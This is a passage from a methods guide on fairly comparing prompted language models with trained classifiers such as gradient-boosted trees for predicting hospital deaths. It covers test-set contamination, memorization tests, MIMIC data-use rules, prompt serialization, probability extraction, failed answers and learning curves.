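In ClinicRealm, Zhu and colleagues faced this problem with three older clinical language models trained on notes from MIMIC-III. The models' developers had not published which patients the notes came from, so the researchers could not remove those patients from the test set. They treated the models' scores as an optimistic upper bound.

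Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, a framework for economists, define exactly when a test score is free of this bias. For each record r, let Dᵣ be 1 if the researchers sample it for their test and 0 if they do not. Let tᵣ be the record's training status, meaning whether it was in the language model's training data. Their condition of "no training leakage" is:

E[ Σ Dᵣ × ( P(tᵣ | Dᵣ = 1) / P(tᵣ) − 1 ) × lossᵣ ] = 0

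E is the expected value, and the sum covers every record in the population of interest. The loss is the model's error on a record, such as the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome. The fraction measures how much more or less likely a record's training status becomes once we know the researchers sampled it. If sampling is unrelated to training status, the fraction is 1, the bracket is 0, and there is no bias.

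For example, suppose half of a population of 10,000 records was in the training data. The model's average loss is 0.02 on those records and 0.10 on the others, so the population average is 0.06. The researchers take their test set from a public archive, and 90% of it was in the training data. Dividing each group's share of the test set by its share of the population gives 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for records in the training data and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for the rest. The average loss on the test set is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.028, less than half the population average.

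The condition can hold even when the model has seen many of the test records. Ludwig and colleagues note that a random sample from a complete, known collection satisfies it, because the draw does not depend on which records were in the training data. In the example, such a sample would give an average loss of about 0.06, which is correct for that population. But a hospital wants to predict for future patients, who cannot have been in the training data, and the loss would be nearer 0.10 for them. Drawing test patients at random from MIMIC-IV therefore does not solve the hospital's problem.

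### Testing whether a model has memorized a table

Since developers seldom publish their training data, researchers look for signs of memorization. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) developed four tests that rely on public tables usually being stored as text files with their rows in a fixed order.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
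| Header | Continue the file from its first rows | Memorization of later rows only |
| Row completion | Continue from several consecutive rows at a random place in the file | Records that the model saw in another order or format |
| Feature completion | Supply one very distinctive value missing from a row, such as a name | Memorization of more ordinary values; some tables have no suitable column |
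| First token | Give only the first token of the next row | Memorization of the other columns; a formal test also needs rows in random order |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed the header test on all six datasets that had been freely available online before 2021. For four of these, including a well-known diabetes dataset, at least one of the models also showed evidence of having memorized rows from elsewhere in the file. Passing the header test alone is weaker evidence, because the first rows of popular datasets often appear in online programming notebooks.

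Bordt and colleagues stress that a positive result is strong evidence of memorization but a negative result is only weak evidence against it, since a model may have memorized data that a prompt fails to draw out. This is especially relevant to clinical databases, because a team usually builds its table from raw records with its own code, so no public file has the same rows in the same order. A model could therefore fail to complete the rows even if it had trained on every underlying record.

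About a third of the training data in *Osler* came from MIMIC-IV. When the researchers gave the smaller *Osler* model the openings of 300 MIMIC discharge notes, it never reproduced more than one token in a row. A model can thus learn from a database without being able to reproduce its notes word for word.

Another type of test compares the original data with altered copies. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 20 labelled examples in each prompt and presented every dataset in its original form and in three altered versions. The "perturbed" version changed a few digits that hardly matter for the prediction. The "task" version also reworded the column names, rounded the numbers and left out the dataset's name. The "statistical" version standardized the numbers and named the columns X1, X2 and so on, to remove all meaning. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on four of the ten datasets.

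| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic survival (memorized) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes (memorized) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Intensive or intermediate care (new) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Credit risk (new) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

On the original Titanic data, GPT-4 seemed far better than logistic regression, which scored 0.79, but its advantage almost disappeared in the task format. Noise and reformatting lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points across the memorized datasets but had little effect on the new ones. The fall in the last column also occurs with new data, so it shows how much the model relies on the meaning of the variables rather than memorization.

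The diabetes row shows the limits of this approach. GPT-4 had memorized the dataset, yet its accuracy hardly changed when the data were altered. Either memorization did not help it predict, or it still helped on the altered data.

Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, used multiple-choice questions to look for weaker traces of contamination. The model had to choose a row's missing values from five options, or pick the one real row out of five. On Adult, a census dataset, the models scored 0 out of 250 on both row completion and feature completion, but the multiple-choice test found signs of contamination in every model listed in the results for that dataset. It found such signs in four of eight public datasets.

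Silvestri and colleagues count a model as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing on the real table. This is probably too strict for medical data. A model that knows creatinine and urea tend to rise together could often guess a missing urea value even in an unpublished table. The team also tested altered copies of the table, but swapping values or hiding column names stops a model from using its medical knowledge as well as any memory of the dataset.

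Their test can also miss contamination. It detected none from the diabetes dataset in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although a Llama model of that size had passed the header test for the same dataset in the study by Bordt and colleagues.

If the training data are public, researchers can search them directly. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, did this for Tabula-8B, a language model trained on about four million tables. One of its best results was 99.6% accuracy on a dataset about women's employment. All 753 rows of that dataset were in the training data with their labels, although some column names were slightly different.

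Searching the training data for test rows can also miss other text that gives away the answers. In another task, the model had to predict the weekday of an exercise session from its date and other details. Gorla and Puduppully found none of the test sessions in the training data, but a search for one of the dates together with its weekday gave 844 matches in unrelated tables. The model could have recalled the weekday without having seen any of the test rows. A clinical model might similarly benefit from training on a paper that reports death rates for subgroups of the test patients.

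### Comparing the remedies

Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not help much. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills from the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them exactly. When they told it not to use any information from after the bill was introduced, it still completed 330. With 10,000 financial headlines, a similar instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73.

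Private data offer better protection. If a hospital's records have never left its systems, no developer can have trained on them, but outsiders cannot check the result. The protection can also end when the team sends the records to a company's model, because the company may keep them and use them in later training. Data behind a registration page fall in between. Bordt and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4 had memorized the rows of the credit dataset, which requires registration to download, but the model could give its column names. MIMIC-IV has stricter access rules, yet many published papers describe its patients.

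Recent data protect against contamination if they are newer than the model. Ludwig and colleagues recommend using a language model with published weights and testing it on documents that appeared after the weights did. They argue that this does not work for closed models, such as the GPT and Claude families, because the training data are secret and the companies may keep updating the models. The developer's stated cutoff date is a weaker guarantee than the date the weights were published. Bigan and Dufour relied on stated cutoffs when they chose recently published datasets, two of which appeared before the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that they used.

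The publication date of a dataset can also mislead. Hospitals may have treated the patients years earlier, and the researchers may already have described them in a conference abstract, a preprint or a paper on a related question. A model could have learned from those reports which predictors mattered in that cohort, so the team should search for them. The safest choice is to test on patients admitted after the model's weights were fixed, since nobody could have reported their outcomes before then. The team must then wait for enough outcomes, and may have to start again when a new model comes out.

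Perturbed copies are the easiest remedy and work with existing data. But small changes to a laboratory value can alter a patient's real risk, and perturbation does not remove what a model has learned from papers about the dataset. The team should run both models on the original and perturbed data. If the trees lose 0.01 in AUROC and the language model loses 0.06, the changes destroyed little information, and memorization becomes a likely explanation for the language model's larger loss. If both lose 0.06, the perturbed copy is probably just harder to predict from.

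### What the MIMIC rules allow

For MIMIC, the choice of language model also depends on the data-use rules. PhysioNet, the platform that distributes the database, requires users to agree not to share access with anyone else. Its current guidance, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), states that this agreement prohibits sending the data to third parties through online platforms or APIs, the interfaces through which programs use a company's model. PhysioNet strongly recommends running language models locally.

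The same notice sets conditions for teams that do use a cloud service or an API. The provider must not retain any data, and the team must verify that the provider does not train on the data or let people review them. If the team cannot fully verify this, it must not use the service. These conditions are hard to reconcile with the general ban, so a team that plans to rely on them should ask PhysioNet first. PhysioNet does not endorse any provider and holds researchers responsible for complying.

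Older studies are not a reliable guide to what is allowed now. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested specific services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI with human review turned off, but the 2025 notice names none. PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) lists no newer rule on language models up to early November, but warns of long delays for applicants for access to restricted data.

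These rules affect which comparisons a team can make. *Osler* processed all its MIMIC data on local hardware. Li and colleagues included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which a hospital cannot download and run itself. A team restricted to local models cannot test such systems, so even if its trees beat every language model it could run, they may still do worse than a closed model.

Local models are easier to test fairly because their weights stay fixed and have a known release date. A hospital could test a closed model on its own patients under a contract that protects their data. It would then have to score its tree-based classifiers on the same patients, since a score from MIMIC would come from a different test set.

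## Turning a record into a prompt and an answer into a probability

Unlike a trained classifier, a prompted language model requires the team to write the patient's row as text (serialization) and convert the model's answer into a risk. Both steps involve many small choices that can change the score, so the team should make these choices using data from development patients before it opens the test set.

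### One patient, from table to number

One patient in the invented hospital's development set is a 71-year-old woman. The table shows part of her row at the 24-hour mark and the text a script could write from it.

| Field in the hospital's table | Stored value | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| age | 71 | Age: 71 years |
| hr_last | 118 | Heart rate, latest: 118 per minute |
| creat_last | 1.8325792 | Creatinine, latest: 1.8 mg/dL (reference range 0.6 to 1.1) |
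| lact_h2, lact_h9, lact_h19 | 2.3, 3.2, 4.1 | Lactate: 2.3 mmol/L at hour 2, 3.2 at hour 9, 4.1 at hour 19 |
| alb_last | (empty) | Albumin: no result by hour 24 |

The script puts a sentence about the population before these lines ("The patient is an adult who entered a general hospital 24 hours ago and is still there"). It puts the question "Will this patient die before discharge?" after them, with two permitted answers, A for yes and B for no. The software sends this text to the model in a new call. If the model gives A a probability of 0.27 as the next token and B a probability of 0.63, the software stores a risk of 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63), or 30%. The trees calculate their risk from the same row.

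The language model needs units to interpret a number. A creatinine of 162 is high in µmol/L but implausible in mg/dL. The trees do not need the unit, as long as every row uses the same one. Lee and colleagues wrote the units into the field names, as in "heart_rate_bpm" and "temperature_F". Reading a few finished prompts is a good way to check that the units are there. *EHRStruct* (Yang, Zhao and Shen, 2025), a benchmark that tests language models on structured hospital records, includes sample prompts with a column called "UNITS". For temperature, the entries are "TEMP ORAL" and "TEMP TYMPANIC", which give the place of measurement but not the scale.

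The long creatinine value in the table comes from converting 162 µmol/L to mg/dL. Rounding it to 1.8 loses nothing that matters, but rounding to one decimal place would also turn a troponin (a marker of heart damage) of 0.04 ng/mL into 0.0. The team should therefore round each variable to the precision the laboratory reports, and give both models the rounded values.

A reference range that is the same for every patient gives the trees no additional information. If the range depends on age or sex, or if the laboratory attaches a "high" flag to the result, the trees should get that range or flag as a column.

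Most clinical tables have many gaps. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths and sepsis from intensive care datasets in which between 65% and 98% of the possible measurements were missing. It included only the existing measurements in the prompt, which keeps the prompt short. But a missing test can be informative, since doctors tend to order lactate for patients who worry them. If the classifier has a column showing whether staff measured lactate, the prompt should also show when there is no lactate result. A placeholder such as 0 or 999 is risky because the language model may treat it as a real value.

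Repeated measurements raise a similar issue. If the prompt lists three lactates and the trees get only the last one, a rise in lactate appears in the language model's input but not in the trees'. The team could add the first value, the highest value and the change over time as columns. It could also put these summaries in the prompt, because language models have not always calculated them reliably. EHRStruct includes tasks that require counting, averaging or adding up one patient's measurements. On synthetic patients, GPT-4.1 was right 52%, 56% and 48% of the time, respectively, and Gemini 2.5 92%, 82% and 83%. On real intensive care records, Gemini 2.5 fell to 47% for averages and 36% for sums. Newer models probably do better, but a script can do the arithmetic for free and give both models the same numbers.

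The order of the fields may change a language model's answer, though it has almost no effect on tree-based models. The prompt should list the fields in one fixed order, and the team can shuffle that order for some development patients to see how much the predicted risks change. Order matters even more if a record is too long for the model. Lee and colleagues cut such prompts from the beginning for one older model, Pythia-2.8B, to keep the question at the end, so the model lost whatever came first.

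The script should also look up fields by name, not by position. Jang and colleagues found that the usual preprocessing of one public dataset took age, height and weight from fixed rows. When a sensor reading appeared among those rows, the values shifted. This affected 207 of 11,988 patients and produced heights such as 1 cm.

### Field names: a strength or extra information?

The word "lactate" and the unit "mmol/L" let the language model apply what it has learned about lactate to the number beside them. The trees cannot use either. To decide whether this is fair, the team can check whether the prompt contains any fact about the patient that is missing from the trees' row. The meaning of "lactate" is public knowledge and the same for every patient, so the ability to use it is a legitimate strength. For a hospital without labelled data, that ability is the main reason to try a language model.

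The same reasoning applies to codes. If the trees get a diagnosis code from an earlier stay and the prompt spells out the code's official title, both models get the same information. But suppose a drug order reads "morphine, comfort care only" and the team's table keeps only "morphine". A prompt with the full text includes the reason for the drug, which is information about the patient that the trees don't get. The team should either add that information to the table as a column or remove it from the prompt.

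A template can also introduce claims that are not in the record. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) turned the records of 660 hospital patients into text with a template that began "Hospitalized patient of age [value] getting worse". Because "getting worse" appeared for every patient, it could not help the model tell patients apart, but it could raise all of the model's estimates.

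The team can measure how much the variable names contribute by rerunning the language model with neutral ones. For several hundred development patients, it replaces names and units, so that "Lactate: 4.1 mmol/L" becomes "Variable 7: 4.1", and keeps the values, their order and the question unchanged. If the model's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.62, most of its ability to rank these patients would have come from knowing what the variables were. Such a fall suggests that the model would do badly in a hospital whose columns have cryptic names that nobody has translated, but it isn't a sign that the comparison is unfair.

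If the AUROC hardly falls, the team should find out why. The model may be identifying some variables from their values, since a number near 7.4 is probably a blood pH and one near 140 may be sodium. Standardizing the numbers, as Bordt and colleagues did in the most heavily altered version of their datasets, removes those clues. The model may also be relying mostly on one field with an obvious meaning, such as a free-text entry. Testing with neutral names, like testing for memorization with altered tables, cannot distinguish medical knowledge from memory of a published dataset.

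A classifier trained on the prompt text is a useful control for checking whether serialization preserved the information needed for prediction. Lee and colleagues trained logistic regression on weighted counts of the words in each serialized record. Its AUROC for death in hospital was 0.879, compared with 0.902 for XGBoost and 0.899 for the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B, which used no labelled patients. The two classifiers learned from at most 1,000 labelled admissions, so these figures do not show how well they could perform with all the data. However, the figures suggest that most of the useful information survived serialization.

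### What EHRStruct found about formats and models

EHRStruct is the most direct test of how the layout of a record affects the answer. It has 11 tasks, from looking up values to predicting death. Each task has 100 questions from Synthea, which generates artificial patients, and 100 from eICU, a database of real intensive care stays. Yang and colleagues tested 20 language models and wrote the records in four formats: plain text with columns separated by vertical bars, LaTeX table code, a graph in which each row becomes a set of linked field-value pairs, and ordinary sentences.

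The format had a large effect on arithmetic, but the direction varied by model. When models had to add two amounts from a patient's row, switching from plain text to sentences raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 24% to 59% and Qwen-72B's from 29% to 64%, but lowered Gemini 2.5's from 100% to 77%.

No format was consistently better for tasks that require medical knowledge. The table shows AUROCs for predicting death among the artificial patients and includes only the models with a score in every format.

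| Model | Plain text | LaTeX table | Graph | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.581 | 0.593 | 0.531 | 0.509 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.556 | 0.533 | 0.540 | 0.550 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.528 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.577 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.562 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.587 | 0.575 | 0.568 | 0.581 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.528 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.556 |

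These differences are too small to support a choice of format. The models had to answer 0 or 1, and for such answers AUROC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. The values 0.528, 0.556 and 0.583 recur in the table, and they are exactly what a model would score by correctly predicting one, two or three of 18 deaths with no false alarms. If that is how they arose, Gemini 1.5 correctly predicted two more deaths with its best format than with its worst.

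The low scores are also weak evidence of how well these models could rank real patients. The question in the sample prompt for this task is whether the patient "is likely to die during the simulation", with no time window, and the prompt's table mixes vital signs with answers about housing and sleep. On the real intensive care patients, the best AUROCs for death were 0.633 for GPT-4.1 and 0.611 for Gemini 2.5.

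General-purpose models did better than the nine medical ones, but none of the medical models has a score for any task that needs medical knowledge. Yang and colleagues suggest that the medical models had trained mostly on running text and had seen few tables. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the benchmark does not include trained classifiers. The results also probably contain an error, because each of the four Qwen models has the same scores on the artificial patients as on the real ones across all 11 tasks, which is very unlikely with different questions.

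A format that suits one model may not suit another. A team designing its own comparison should therefore try two or three formats on development patients for each language model it plans to test, and count this as part of choosing the prompt.

### Three ways to get a score

**A stated probability.** The researcher asks the model for a number between 0 and 1, and software extracts it from the answer. This works with any model and lets the model reason first. The software needs exact rules for reading the answer, because "20", "20%", "0.20" and "one in five" can all mean the same thing. The rules also need to identify which outcome the number refers to, since "survival, 90% confident" means a 10% risk of death.

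**The relative probability of "yes" and "no".** Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a raw score, or logit, for every token it could produce. The software takes the logits for the two permitted answers and ignores the rest:

risk = e^(ℓ_yes / T) / (e^(ℓ_yes / T) + e^(ℓ_no / T))

Here ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the two logits and T is a constant called the temperature. With T = 1, the formula gives the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", as in the example of the 71-year-old woman. A larger T moves every risk towards 50% but doesn't change how the patients rank by risk. Lee and colleagues used two such constants one after the other, 1.07 and 1.0748, which would change the woman's risk from 30% to 32%.

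Single letters are convenient answers because "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space before it can be three different tokens. The software should record the total probability of the two letters. If A has a probability of 0.002 and B has 0.003, the formula returns 40%, although the model was almost certain to write something else. Some models favour whichever option comes first, so the team can run the prompt with the options in both orders and average the two risks.

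To average repeated runs, the software sends the same prompt many times, with settings that allow the answer to vary, and counts how often the model predicts death. Three predictions of death in ten runs give a risk of 30%. Ten runs allow only 11 different scores. If the model would predict death in 20% of a very large number of runs, an estimate from ten runs will typically be off by about 13 percentage points, and one from 30 runs by about 7. Running the prompt 30 times for each of the 2,000 test patients takes 60,000 calls.

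Repeated runs measure how consistent the model is, not the patient's risk. A model that always named the more likely outcome would predict survival on every run for a patient with a 5% risk of dying and for one with a 40% risk, so both patients would get a score of zero.

### Rounded answers and ties

Stated probabilities tend to cluster on a few round numbers. Jang and colleagues asked the open model gpt-oss-120b to state the risk of death for each of 3,228 intensive care patients, without letting it reason first. It used only 55 different values, and 37% of the patients got the same one. The token-based formula gave 1,375 different values for the same patients.

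Patients with the same score cannot be ranked against each other, and AUROC counts each such pair as half correct. The following example has two patients who died and four who survived. The last column shows a yes-or-no answer, which is "yes" when the risk is at least 0.20.

| Patient | Outcome | Exact score | Rounded to tenths | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Died | 0.24 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 2 | Died | 0.17 | 0.2 | No |
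| 3 | Survived | 0.22 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 4 | Survived | 0.16 | 0.2 | No |
| 5 | Survived | 0.12 | 0.1 | No |
| 6 | Survived | 0.08 | 0.1 | No |
| AUROC | | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.625 |

Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives eight pairs. The exact scores rank seven of them correctly, for a result of 7/8 = 0.875. The one error is that patient 2, who died, scores below a survivor. After rounding, four pairs are correct and four are ties, which count as half, so the result is (4 + 2)/8 = 0.75. With yes-or-no answers, three pairs are correct, one is wrong and four are ties, so the result is (3 + 2)/8 = 0.625. The model's judgement of the patients is the same in all three columns, so a comparison that takes yes-or-no answers from the language model and exact probabilities from the trees puts the language model at a disadvantage.

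Rounding can also raise AUROC, because a pair in the wrong order gains half a point when it becomes a tie. The team should check how its software scores ties. In the rounded column, counting every tie as correct would give an AUROC of 1.0, and counting every tie as wrong would give 0.5. A program can accidentally count ties as correct or wrong in a similar way if it sorts patients by score and leaves tied patients in file order.

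### Which method predicts best?

Early comparisons favoured token probabilities. Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, tested six open models on four sets of medical exam questions and on questions about patients' social history, such as smoking and employment. Token probabilities usually separated right from wrong answers better than the probabilities the models stated. On US licensing questions, for example, Gemma 2 27B had an AUROC of 0.902 with token probabilities and 0.854 with stated ones. The advantage was larger for small models and close to zero for Qwen2-72B on several datasets. Stated probabilities were usually multiples of 10%, and although each question had only two possible answers, a model sometimes gave the one it chose a probability below 50%.

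An exam question has a fixed answer, so these probabilities represent confidence in a fact. Predicting death is different because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Gao and colleagues tested both methods on a task closer to clinical prediction, estimating whether each of 660 patients had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. With the two models they used, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, both methods did about as well as guessing. The mean AUROC was 0.499 for token probabilities and 0.509 for stated ones, and XGBoost did better on all three diagnoses.

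The token-based risks in that study all lay between 0.323 and 0.337, so they barely varied between patients. Such a narrow range doesn't rule out good ranking, but it is a reason to check the prompt and the code before concluding that the model can't do the task. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, also describe near-identical answers for every row as a common failure. They applied the token formula to 31 tables from medicine, finance and other fields. The median AUROC for GPT-4o-mini was 0.72, but it exceeded 0.9 on some tasks and was no better than chance on others. A team can check for near-identical scores before using any outcome labels.

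Some more recent results for token probabilities are much better. Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.899 for Qwen3.5-9B using this method. With the same prompts and formula, the smaller Qwen3.5-2B reached only 0.711 for death, and its 0.421 for a long stay was worse than guessing. The result therefore depends on the model as well as the method, so a failure with one model is weak evidence about another.

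The way a prompt ends also affects the model's probabilities. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on simple problems with coins and dice. The models usually chose the most likely outcome when it was one of several listed options, but when they had to continue a sentence, their next-token probabilities often favoured an unlikely outcome. This is a reason to read the probabilities after a question with fixed options rather than after an unfinished sentence such as "The patient will".

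The biggest limitation of token probabilities is that they work badly after written reasoning, which many current models produce by default. When Jang and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b reason before answering, the probability of its chosen answer was at least 0.9998 for every patient. In 72% of cases, the reasoning ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", so the next token only repeated a decision already in the text. The reasoning also tended to be one-sided. For one patient, the model listed only signs of decline and predicted death in one run, and listed only signs of recovery and predicted survival in another.

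For models that reason before answering, this leaves two methods, stated probabilities and repeated runs. Jang and colleagues compared the two for gpt-oss-120b and found that repeated runs had higher average precision only with about 30 or more runs per patient, so they used a single stated probability for their other tests of zero-shot models. The choice may also depend on what a company's interface returns. In 2024, Gu and colleagues noted that the Gemini and Claude interfaces did not return token probabilities.

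A sensible procedure is to try the available methods on development patients, choose one for each language model, and report the choice. None of these methods guarantees risks on the right scale. In a test by Lee and colleagues, the adapted model predicted an average risk of death of 31.2%, but 2.6% of the patients died.

### Rules for running the calls

Each patient should have a separate call with no memory of earlier ones. If one call includes several patients, the model can compare them, which the trees cannot do, and a patient's predicted risk may depend on who else is in the batch. Long conversations have the same problem. Kuo and colleagues used a single web session for all 435 of their patients, so it is hard to treat the answers as independent. Separate calls also match how a hospital would use the model, one admission at a time.

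The team must use the same model for every patient. Because a company can change the model behind a product name such as "ChatGPT", the team should request a dated version if the provider offers one, or download the weights and record a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does). Old versions also become unavailable. When Jang and colleagues wanted to repeat an earlier method that used ChatGPT to write descriptions of variables, they could no longer get the original version, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for the new datasets.

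For every call, the software should save the full prompt, the raw answer, the date, the model version and the settings, including the temperature, the limit on answer length, and whether the model may reason first. Keeping the raw answers lets the team correct a parsing error without running the model again. For a local model, the team should also record the numerical precision of the weights. Lee and colleagues ran compressed 8-bit versions on a laptop, and these may give slightly different probabilities from the full model. They also recorded a checksum for the code that read out the probabilities.

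### Refused and malformed answers

Some calls produce no usable number. The model may decline to predict a death, give a range such as "20 to 40%", describe the risk in words, or reach its length limit before answering. The team should not translate "high risk" into a number of its own choosing. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, point out that patients vary widely in how they interpret terms like "rare" and "common", and that their interpretations often differ from the official definitions.

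Many studies leave out failed answers. Gu and colleagues did so, probably with little effect, because less than 1% of answers were invalid in most of their runs. Dropping failures can bias the results when they are more common among patients with one outcome. This is plausible in a hospital, where the sickest patients have the longest records and a model may be less likely to give a number for someone who is clearly dying.

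Suppose the language model answers for every patient in the invented test set except 40 of the 200 who died. Its AUROC among the patients with answers is 0.85. The trees give a risk for all 2,000 patients and have an AUROC of 0.82, so the language model seems to be ahead. The team then assigns the language model's median risk to each of the 40 patients. Each now ranks above about half of the survivors and contributes about 0.5 to the average. With all 200 deaths included, the language model's AUROC is (160 × 0.85 + 40 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.78, which is lower than the trees' 0.82.

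Scoring the trees on only the 1,960 patients with answers would compare both models on the same patients, but the hospital would still need a risk estimate for the other 40. Mortality among the 1,960 is also lower, at 8.2% compared with 10% among all 2,000.

Excluding patients before the test can have a similar effect. In a public sepsis dataset, Jang and colleagues removed 65 patients who had no usable measurements, reasoning that no classifier could learn from them. All 65 were labeled as having sepsis, so the exclusion removed about 4% of the sepsis cases. It applied equally to every model, but a hospital would still have to decide what to do with such patients.

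The team should write down its rule for failures before the test. For example, the software could repeat a failed call twice with the same prompt and, if it still fails, assign the median of the model's valid risks. The median is better than the hospital's death rate because it requires no labels and stays on the model's own scale. If the model's risks average 31% and the death rate is 10%, assigning the death rate to a patient whose calls failed would place that patient near the bottom of the ranking.

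Researchers should report how many calls failed, separately for patients who died and those who survived, and should keep failures apart from poor predictions. EHRStruct's tables use one symbol for "no valid output", but in the text some medical models are described as having AUROCs below 0.5 on tasks where the tables show only that symbol. A reader therefore cannot tell whether these models failed to answer or answered worse than chance.

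## The labelled patients and tuning effort each side receives

Two models can share a test set, an endpoint and all their inputs but have learned from very different numbers of patients. Comparing a zero-shot language model with a classifier trained on thousands of patients answers only the question of whether the language model could replace the classifier. Brown and colleagues were addressing that question when they compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees. The trees performed better, but this does not show how they would have performed if trained on only 20 patients.

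### Drawing a learning curve

To find that out, a team has to vary the number of labelled patients. The invented hospital could draw random samples of 20, 100, 500 and 2,000 patients from its development set. For each sample, it tunes and trains its classifiers on those patients, puts the same patients in the language model's prompt as examples, and scores both models on the 2,000 test patients. The AUROCs might look like this:

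| Labelled patients | Expected deaths among them | Best trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Not possible | 0.79 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 (100 examples) |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.84 | 0.80 (100 examples) |
| 8,000 | 800 | 0.86 | 0.80 (100 examples) |

The two models perform equally well with 500 labelled patients, so the language model's prior training is worth about that many on this task. A clinic with 100 labelled patients would do better with the language model, and this hospital would do better with its trees. The row for zero patients shows that the 100 examples add only 0.01 to the language model's score, so collecting them may not be worthwhile for the clinic.

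The language model stays at 100 examples because the software must resend them with every prediction. In the prompts that Bigan and Dufour used, each example patient took up to 14 tokens per feature. With 20 features, 500 patients would need up to 140,000 tokens, more than the 128,000 that GPT-4o can accept. Newer models accept longer prompts, but the hospital would pay for those tokens 2,000 times, once for each prediction.

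The team should draw several samples of each size, because a classifier trained on 20 patients depends heavily on which 20 it gets. At 10% mortality, about one in eight random samples of 20 contains no deaths, and no classifier can learn from such a sample. The team should report the average and spread of the results at each size, and choose all the sizes before it opens the test set.

Many researchers avoid samples without deaths by fixing the number of deaths in advance. If 10% of a hospital's patients die, a sample of 20 patients with two deaths keeps the hospital's rate. To build a balanced sample of ten deaths and ten survivors, the hospital would have to know the outcomes of about 100 patients. A study that uses a balanced sample should report how many records were checked to find the deaths.

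A clinic that really has only 20 labelled patients cannot draw this curve itself because, as Bigan and Dufour point out, it would be nearly impossible to set any of them aside for testing. It has to rely on a curve from a larger hospital and hope that its own patients are similar.

### A trained side worth beating

If the team tries only one classifier and leaves its settings at their defaults, the classifier's curve may be too low. The classifier will then seem to need more labelled patients to match the language model than a well-tuned one would.

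Logistic regression belongs in every comparison, with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. The software minimizes

total error + λ × (b₁² + … + bₖ²)

where the total error is the usual one for logistic regression and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the two patients who died in a sample of 20 are also the only two with a lactate above 4 mmol/L. Without a penalty, the fit keeps improving as the lactate coefficient grows, and the model ends up giving everyone a risk close to 0% or 100%. The penalty stops this. The team should first put all the predictors on the same scale, so that the penalty treats them alike.

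Gradient-boosted trees have more settings, such as the number of trees, their depth and the minimum number of patients on each side of a split. The defaults suit larger datasets. LightGBM, a popular implementation, sets the minimum per side to 20 by default, so it cannot make a single split with fewer than 40 training patients. It then gives every patient the same risk, and its AUROC is 0.5. A reader could mistake this for evidence that trees cannot learn from small samples.

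Cross-validation lets the team choose settings without touching the test set. The invented hospital divides its 8,000 development patients into five groups of 1,600. For each combination of settings, it trains the trees on four groups and scores them on the fifth, repeating until each group has been used once for scoring. It picks the settings with the best average score and trains the final model on all 8,000 patients. For a learning curve, the team has to repeat this whole process within each sample. If it tunes the trees on 8,000 patients and then trains them on 20, the score doesn't measure how well they do with only 20 labelled patients, because the choice of settings used the labels of all 8,000.

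TabPFN, the model pretrained on synthetic tables, needs much less tuning. The team supplies all the labelled rows together with the new patients' rows, and the model returns the new patients' risks without any change to its weights. This resembles a few-shot prompt, except that TabPFN works directly with the numbers and its pretraining contains no information about clinical variables such as lactate. It is also fast, so there is little reason to leave it out of the comparison. *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data* (Huet-Dastarac, Dankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that applying TabPFN to 1,000 labelled and 10,000 new patients took about six seconds, compared with 20 minutes to tune, train and run LightGBM.

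The choice of input columns matters as much as the choice of algorithm. Long medical histories contain thousands of different codes, most of which appear in very few patients. A simple remedy is to group the codes and count them. In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) sorted diagnoses and drugs into 388 broad categories, such as "ischemic heart diseases", and counted how often each occurred in the year before the prediction and, separately, in all earlier years. They passed the resulting 776 columns per patient to LightGBM or TabPFN.

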